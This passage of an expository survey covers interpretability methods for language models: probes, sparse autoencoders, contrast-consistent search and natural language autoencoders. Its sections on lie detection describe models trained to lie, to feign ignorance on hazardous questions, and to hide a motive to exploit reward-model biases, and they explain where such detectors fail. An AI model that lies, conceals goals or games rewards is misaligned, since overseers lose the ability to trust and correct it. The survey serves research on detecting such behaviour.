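which is how much the activation R reduces the uncertainty about the tag T. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, apart from sampling error, and a better probe gives a closer one. So they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also see no reason to penalise memorising, which is part of knowing a language.

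Their argument has an awkward consequence for probing in general. A network computes its activations from a sentence S, and the data-processing inequality states that processing can lose information but never add any:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

A layer's activations are computed from the input sentence, so they cannot hold more information about grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is very likely, someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its activations, so the two hold the same amount of information about grammar. A perfect probe would then measure how much English sentences reveal about parts of speech, and nothing about the network.

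In their experiments, the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech started at 3.61 bits. A strong probe reduced it to 0.23 bits using BERT, a language model from 2018, and to 0.39 bits using fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's advantage was about 4% of the original uncertainty, and BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the advantage was at most 12%.

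A network can put its input's information into a more convenient form, as later visual areas of the brain do with the retina's output. Pimentel and colleagues agree that many researchers probably care about ease of extraction, but they knew of no rigorous definition of it.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered one that same year. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and they use it to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label at 0.5 costs 1 bit and one at 0.99 costs about 0.014. The total is

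L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over all later labels. A probe that needs few examples produces a short message.

Using ELMo's first layer, their probe was 97.5% accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on random tags. The difference was much larger in the amount of data needed to send the tags, which was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. Using ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took 302 kilobits to send, against 173 for the real ones.

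Another version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and Voita and Titov reached the same conclusions with it. The block-by-block version usually gives a tighter estimate, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

### Properties the network did not need

A network may not use information that a probe can easily extract from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%.

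Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started with random embeddings, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not the training set varied in tense.

Ravichander and colleagues then invented a task in which networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, perhaps because they had less room for it.

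Glaser and colleagues make a similar point about brains. A powerful decoder might classify images from recordings of the retina, but that would not make image classification the retina's purpose. Finding out whether a system uses a probed direction requires an intervention, which a later section covers.

### A sentiment probe on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for how many would seem to respond by chance.

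*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT. All of the network's weights were random, so it had learned nothing about language. A probe trained on its activations could still distinguish positive from negative film reviews better than chance.

A random network still gives each word its own vector, so "awful" always enters as the same list of numbers, and some trace of it remains after the random layers. The probe can learn from the labels that this trace goes with bad reviews. As with the untrained vision networks in the previous section, some of the structure is already in the input.

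To test a probe against a random baseline, a researcher makes B copies of the network with different random weights and repeats the whole analysis on each, including the training of the probe. If m of the copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, if none matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven match it, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference. If none matches, 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

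When the researchers ran this test with 1,000 sentences and 100 untrained, random copies of BERT, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. BERT may still represent sentiment, but this probe's accuracy is poor evidence that it does, since an untrained network gives similar results.

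The choice of baseline also affects what a probe's result shows. In a test on the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers kept a small language model's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones. This baseline isolates what the later layers add. Randomising the whole model would also have removed what it had learned about place names in its embeddings.

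### Labels that go with something else

A random baseline doesn't help if the trained network really does represent something, but not what the label describes. In the example with the apples, a response to colour looked like a response to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues give measures that can separate them. The sensitivity of a response r to a feature s is

I(s; r) / H(s),

the fraction of the uncertainty about s that r removes. Conditional sensitivity is the same fraction when another feature, n, is already known:

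I(s; r | n) / H(s | n).

Suppose an experimenter shows a participant 100 apples: 40 ripe red ones, 10 ripe green ones, 10 unripe red ones and 40 unripe green ones. If the brain response depends only on colour, a probe for ripeness will be right 80% of the time, and the sensitivity to ripeness will be about 0.28. But the response never changes among apples of the same colour, so the conditional sensitivity is zero. If every ripe apple had been red and every unripe one green, H(s|n) would be zero and the conditional sensitivity would be undefined.

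Testing for conditional sensitivity helps only if the experimenter has thought of the confounding feature, such as colour. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe for lies that transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, so it seems not to have been detecting subject matter. But the paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected a fiction game instead of lies, because all the prompts for lies began with an invitation to play one, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions.

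### Truth and lies in new settings

One way to expose such a shortcut is to test the probe on examples where the shortcut fails. Researchers have done this extensively with probes for truth and deception, because a reliable lie detector would be useful for checking AI systems. They often report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

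In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional stories. Each probe also worked well on the other four kinds, but nearly all of them failed, with scores around 0.55, when a model changed its answer to agree with a user.

The probes also failed when a model was told to play a dishonest person, so that making a true statement counted as lying. A probe trained on that setting scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. We would expect this if the probe had partly learned to detect truth, because its training data labelled true statements as lies.

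A single probe trained on all the settings together did well on all of them, so the model may still have a general representation of truth despite these failures. When the training examples are all of one kind, many directions fit the labels, and training may pick one that doesn't work in other settings. Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new setting, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. But this comparison requires labels from the new setting, which an observer hoping to reuse an old probe doesn't have.

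Labels for lies are hard to get because a model that has learned to say something false may have come to believe it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found limited evidence that most of the models other researchers had trained to lie still believed the truth, so they trained 13 new ones and checked what those models believed. One model denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentence about a trip to a bakery into French. It also wrote in its reasoning that the user was female.

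Two kinds of probe and a third detector based on word probabilities had a median accuracy of 81–85% on models that were only prompted to lie, compared with 50% for guessing. On the models trained to lie, this fell to between 50% and 65%. Cooney and colleagues point out that any such test is circular, because researchers can't label a statement as a lie unless they already have some other way to detect what the model believes. They also found a calibration error in a prominent 2025 study of deception probes. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest answers, correcting the error reduced the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

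Al Zami and colleagues examined an especially difficult case, in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. An existing probe scored 0.12, far worse than chance. Reversing the probe's sign would have given 0.88, but an observer would need labels from the new setting to know to do that.

High scores on this dataset can also mislead. Most of the lies are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowing the answer scores 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest replies that both read "I do not know the answer." On two of four models, their main directions, derived from deceptive and honest characters, did no better than random directions. They built another direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. That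 direction separated the identical replies clearly on two models and narrowly on a third.

More varied labels can help a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Nearly every label depended on whether a statement contradicted something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so labelling didn't require working out what a particular model secretly believed. They then tested a large probe, which combines information from many words and several layers, on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. The probe separated the two with a score of 0.995, although the text didn't show which model was lying.

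This is strong evidence that probes trained on labelled examples of one kind of falsehood can detect another, even in a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found them ineffective. The researchers could check the result because they knew which model had been trained to have the goal.

### Concepts nobody labelled

A probe can only choose among the labels its user supplied. Hewitt and Liang's probe would assign one of 45 parts of speech to any activation of the right length, even one produced by random characters. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for false statements and deliberately left out statements that are true but misleading, so their probe might miss a model that deceives people by choosing which facts to tell them. A researcher who thought of this kind of deception could label examples of it and train another probe.

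An observer may not be able to tell from an existing probe's errors what to label, though. Rubin and colleagues recorded prefrontal neurons that followed a mouse's progress through each run along a track. A probe trained to predict location from these neurons would have confused the two ends of the track, but those errors alone would not have revealed that the neurons followed progress.

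## Features found in language models without labels

An observer without labels needs another way to choose among the countless directions in a network's activations. The observer can assume something about the concept, for example that a representation of truth obeys the rules of logic, or something about the code, usually that it is sparse. Researchers have tried both on language models.

### A search for truth

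*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. The method starts with yes–no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", each written twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One text in each pair must be true, but the observer doesn't need to know which. The researchers ran both texts through a language model and recorded an activation for each. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No".

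Next, they trained a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero.

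This loss doesn't identify which answer is true. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of 0.01, and so does one that gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No". (If the probabilities don't sum to 1, the original formula is not quite symmetric. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, but replacing each p with 1 − p, to get 0.1 and 0.8, gives 0.02. A later correction, which takes the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the second term, gives 0.02 both ways.) Because of this symmetry between true and false, the observer needs one more bit of information to tell which is which, and a single statement known to be true would provide it.

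Burns and colleagues got this bit by scoring both readings against the correct answers and keeping the better one. They also suggest a way to get it without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, only one can be true, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement. This works only if the observer knows which word means "and", because swapping true and false also turns "and" into "or".

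Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Another test put a series of absurd wrong answers before each question. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method stayed accurate, at 83.8%. This suggested that the method might show what a model represents as true even when its output is false. However, a series of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the wrong answers may not have caused the drop by being wrong.

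### What else satisfies the constraint

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the constraint, not only truth. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains the letter z and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, because its two outputs sum to 1 and one of them is zero. A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that has the same corrected loss but sorts the questions in any way we like.

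These theorems cover all conceivable probes, but a linear probe may be unable to express a given property, and training may not find it. The practical question is therefore which property stands out most in the activations. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked DeepMind's language model Chinchilla about the sentiment of film reviews, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Of 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

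In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is a harder problem to fix. It helps a language model to represent what various people believe, since it has to predict what they write, and each person's beliefs obey roughly the same logic as the truth. (Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt.)

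The logical constraint may have contributed little even when the method worked. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy, almost as good as the full method, using only the direction in which the differences between paired activations varied most. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms of the loss separately on five datasets where the full method did well. Accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the first term, which enforces the logical constraint, and between 81% and 100% with only the second.

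They explain that the second term pulls the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. When the two texts in each pair differ mainly in whether they are true, truth is likely to be one of those directions. Whoever wrote the pairs therefore supplied much of the prior knowledge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even this method requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

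Later work has not solved the problem of distracting features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove them by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) dropped the probe and searched for a set of answers that were logically consistent and that the model could predict from one another. This method worked well on several standard tasks, but it did no better than guessing when the task was to pick the "better" of two poems and the undisclosed criterion was whether a poem mentioned the sun.

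In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods on harder data. One dataset contained political statements that could be sorted by accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. No method was reliable across all the tests, and adding labelled examples from an easier task helped only partly.

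Which end of the direction means "true" can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that contrast-consistent search usually beats chance when there is no preceding conversation, but usually does worse than chance on questions related to a long one. An observer who had correctly identified the "true" end could therefore later have it backwards.

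### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands of concepts at once without being given any of them, whereas contrast-consistent search looks for one that the observer has already chosen. The autoencoder method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which proposes that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is a direction and only a few are active at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, some of it on how the visual cortex might represent natural images.

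The autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = f(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

In the simplest design, f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding number in z is how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise

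L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. TopK designs instead keep only the k largest numbers in z and set the rest to zero.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the autoencoder can use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 of the first and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 of the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second solution. That is right if the network has one feature in the third direction, but if it has two separate features that often occur together in a 3:4 ratio, the autoencoder will tend to merge them.

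Sparsity is one of the assumptions about form that can, in theory, make hidden variables identifiable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data that met this assumption. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active.

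When every feature was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data. One of them, BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of data points instead of to each one, found 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were far more common than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. All four designs then accounted for 71% of the variation, so an observer who checked only the reconstruction would not have noticed that features were missing.

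Hindupur and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each design can find only concepts arranged in the way it assumes. A unit in the simplest design switches on when an activation is far enough along one direction, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK uses the same number of features for every activation, which suits concepts of similar complexity. Comparing features from different designs may therefore reveal as much about the designs as about the network.

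### Naming the features

Training an autoencoder produces a numbered list of directions, called features. To name a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the network, collect the passages in which the feature is most active, and look for what the passages have in common. At first people compared the passages themselves, but an autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers now usually give this task to another language model.

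A common way to test a feature's description is to give it to a language model and have the model predict which new passages activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored descriptions for autoencoders with 32,768 features, using 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, while guessing would give about 0.5.

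The search for directions uses no labels, but naming them does, because the observer has to know which text produced each activation and be able to read it. With the same activations and no text, the observer would know only that feature 1,817 was active at certain moments, often together with certain others. (The next section covers language models that describe activations directly.)

Joshi and colleagues point out that a good description of a feature predicts when the feature will be active, but doesn't show that the network uses it or rule out that a different set of features would fit equally well. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a small example in which GPT-2 had to complete sentences with the right one of two names. Fifteen features responded strongly to particular names, but the model still chose correctly 98% of the time after all fifteen were removed.

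### Whether two runs agree

If an autoencoder recovers features that are really in a network, training it twice should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The order of the features is arbitrary, so they computed the best one-to-one matching between the two autoencoders' features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

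By this standard, two autoencoders for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with larger autoencoders, the figure was 30%. The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one were still in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest available match in the second autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, so the second run had apparently missed the feature.

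These features are not statistically identifiable in practice. The network may still have a definite set of features, since autoencoder training can reach different solutions even when one is best. Agreement was higher for smaller autoencoders, for longer training and for the older design with a sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders of that design, had reported more than 90% agreement.

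*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured how agreement depends on the amount of training data. It compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). For one design on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the proportion of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on smaller samples already reconstructed the model's internal states almost as well as the reference did, so reconstruction quality gives little indication of whether the features are reproducible.

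Even these figures may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues print three examples of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both autoencoders. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same weights, which would make the autoencoders more alike.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall within small subspaces that do recur from run to run, as Gerasimov and colleagues found in a 2026 study described by Ghosh and colleagues. Two runs might recover the same plane but different axes within it. This resembles the problem of separating Gaussian sources, where the data determine the sources only up to a rotation. If so, an observer could trust the plane but should be cautious about naming the axes.

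### Random networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions.

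The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. In a further control, the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. Some trace of each word evidently survived the random layers, as in the earlier probe experiments. Individual words are already sparse, since most are absent from any given sentence.

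Each feature in a random network tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. The description scores did not reflect this difference, because a feature that responds only to "lion" is easy to describe accurately. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess networks in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others, has no symbol of its own in a list of moves, so a random network can't pass it along from the input as it can a word.

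Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one baseline the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder did. A third allowed the decoder directions to move only a limited distance. These were the results for the BatchTopK design:

| Measure | Trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
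| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these measures are weak evidence that the learned directions are the network's own. But the baselines were not entirely random, because part of the autoencoder was still trained in each, and the third required a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the starting direction. A direction can meet that requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, not far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose accepted as a match.

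### What an unlabelled search is good for

When the observer already knows which concept to look for, an autoencoder seems to offer little. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary labelled probes, choosing conditions in which good features ought to help, such as few examples or many wrong labels. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over the best ordinary methods.

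*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) replies that comparisons with labelled probes test autoencoders on the wrong task. Few researchers would have thought to collect examples of country names in Supreme Court citations, but once a search has suggested the concept, anyone can gather fresh examples, label them, and check whether the network distinguishes them better than a random network does.

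When features are used only to suggest concepts, an observer can check each suggestion separately, so it matters little that another run would have suggested different ones. The variation is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to list all of a model's features and confirm that none of them concerns, say, deceiving its users. If a third of the features in one autoencoder are missing from eight others, failing to find a feature in any one autoencoder is poor evidence that the network lacks it.

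## Decoders that bring their own knowledge

In the feature searches of the previous section, a language model described each feature from the passages that activated it. Researchers have also trained language models to take an activation as input and describe it in English. Such a decoder isn't limited to a fixed list of labels or features. But it can also draw on knowledge about the world from its earlier training, so even when its description is correct, an observer can't tell how much of it came from the activation.

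### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a decoder of this kind. The method uses three copies of one language model. The target stays unchanged, the verbalizer turns the target's activations into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into activations.

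1. The target reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. They rescale every activation to length 1.
2. They insert h into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description z, a few short paragraphs long.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without the original passage, and outputs a vector AR(z).
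4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between this vector and the original, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from the correct vectors. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

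FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

### Where the English comes from

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer can write English because it starts as a copy of the target. But the copy has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it produces nonsense.

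Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start". They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training the two together raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

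The method is unsupervised in the sense that nobody tells the verbalizer what an activation really represents. But the summaries are a kind of label, because each one pairs a recorded activation with another model's guess about its content.

A poor set of guesses hardly affects the FVE. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner in which the warm start trained an autoencoder to make implausible claims. This autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

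### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, and the results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% in Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one classification task. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests show only that the descriptions preserve information from the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that they don't depend on a hidden code.

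The descriptions also helped researchers solve a real problem in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

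In another case, the model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation, which produced the new rhyme about half the time. In a second experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" made a model choose odd numbers more often. The edit making the new word more likely could explain the first result, but not the second.

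Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores. The paper reports that an AI auditor with the descriptions discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

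In this test the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained the secret. That matters little to an auditor, because any information in the copy's initial weights was also in the target's. But the test does not show whether the recorded activations contained the secret or only triggered the verbalizer to produce it from its own weights.

### Confabulation

The descriptions often include invented details, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion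 by other means.

They also found that deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The rate of confabulation in their models still stayed roughly level during training, though this difference gave some reason to expect it to fall. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained the method on three other models and found that confabulation got worse. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

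For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released publicly, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the descriptions' claims. Yet a language model given only the descriptions could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Some of these wrong names resemble Grizzell, and a similar name may help the reconstructor almost as much as the right one.

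Lek and colleagues argue that the training formula also fails to reward some true statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The reconstructor's best single guess is therefore zero with or without the description, and the expected squared error stays at 2.

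Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify "right". Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions.

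Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding accuracy directly. During a short final phase of training, a language model compared each description with the text and its likely continuations, and gave a higher reward for true claims. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but when the reward applied throughout training, they became vague. For example, the standard method described a notice about a Korean language event by naming two unrelated universities, while the version rewarded throughout training called it an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is safer but much less informative.

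Bazzani and Mossing also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 for the model they studied. A description could therefore get much of its score by repeating the most recent words.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from explaining what it does. In their example, a description links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case the claim about breaking bad news gently could be false or missing without affecting the score. If the claim does affect the score, its wording has changed the reconstructed vector,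 which might happen whether or not the claim is true.

Denamganaï proves a more general version of this point. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalised" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. The reconstructions would not change, but a human reader would believe the opposite of the intended meaning. The argument resembles Putnam's shuffle and applies to any consistent relabelling. Only the warm start and the penalty on changes of style tie the words to their ordinary meanings.

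To test how much a reader can learn, Denamganaï had language models and other programs choose the true account of a conversation from a set of alternatives. Readers could rule out some alternatives without any evidence, so Denamganaï adjusted the scores much as Gröger and colleagues adjusted theirs for chance. A gain of 0% means a reader did no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect score. When the alternatives described other conversations, readers given the descriptions gained 58–74% for one target model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the alternatives differed from the true account in only one or two details, a language model reading the descriptions gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for another target, Gemma-3-12B. Given the transcript instead, it gained 92–100%. The descriptions evidently identify a conversation much better than they convey its details.

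### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained the ones in *Activation Oracles* (2025) on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about instructions in the text that produced the activation, make yes-or-no classifications, or give the words before or after the recorded position. Because an oracle learns from known answers, it is closer to a labelled probe than a natural language autoencoder is, but it can also answer questions that were not in its training. Training one for a model with 8 billion weights took only 10 hours on a single H100 chip.

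Questions let an observer go straight to the subject of interest, but an oracle can also guess an answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by up to 10 points. When they asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A natural language autoencoder receives no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

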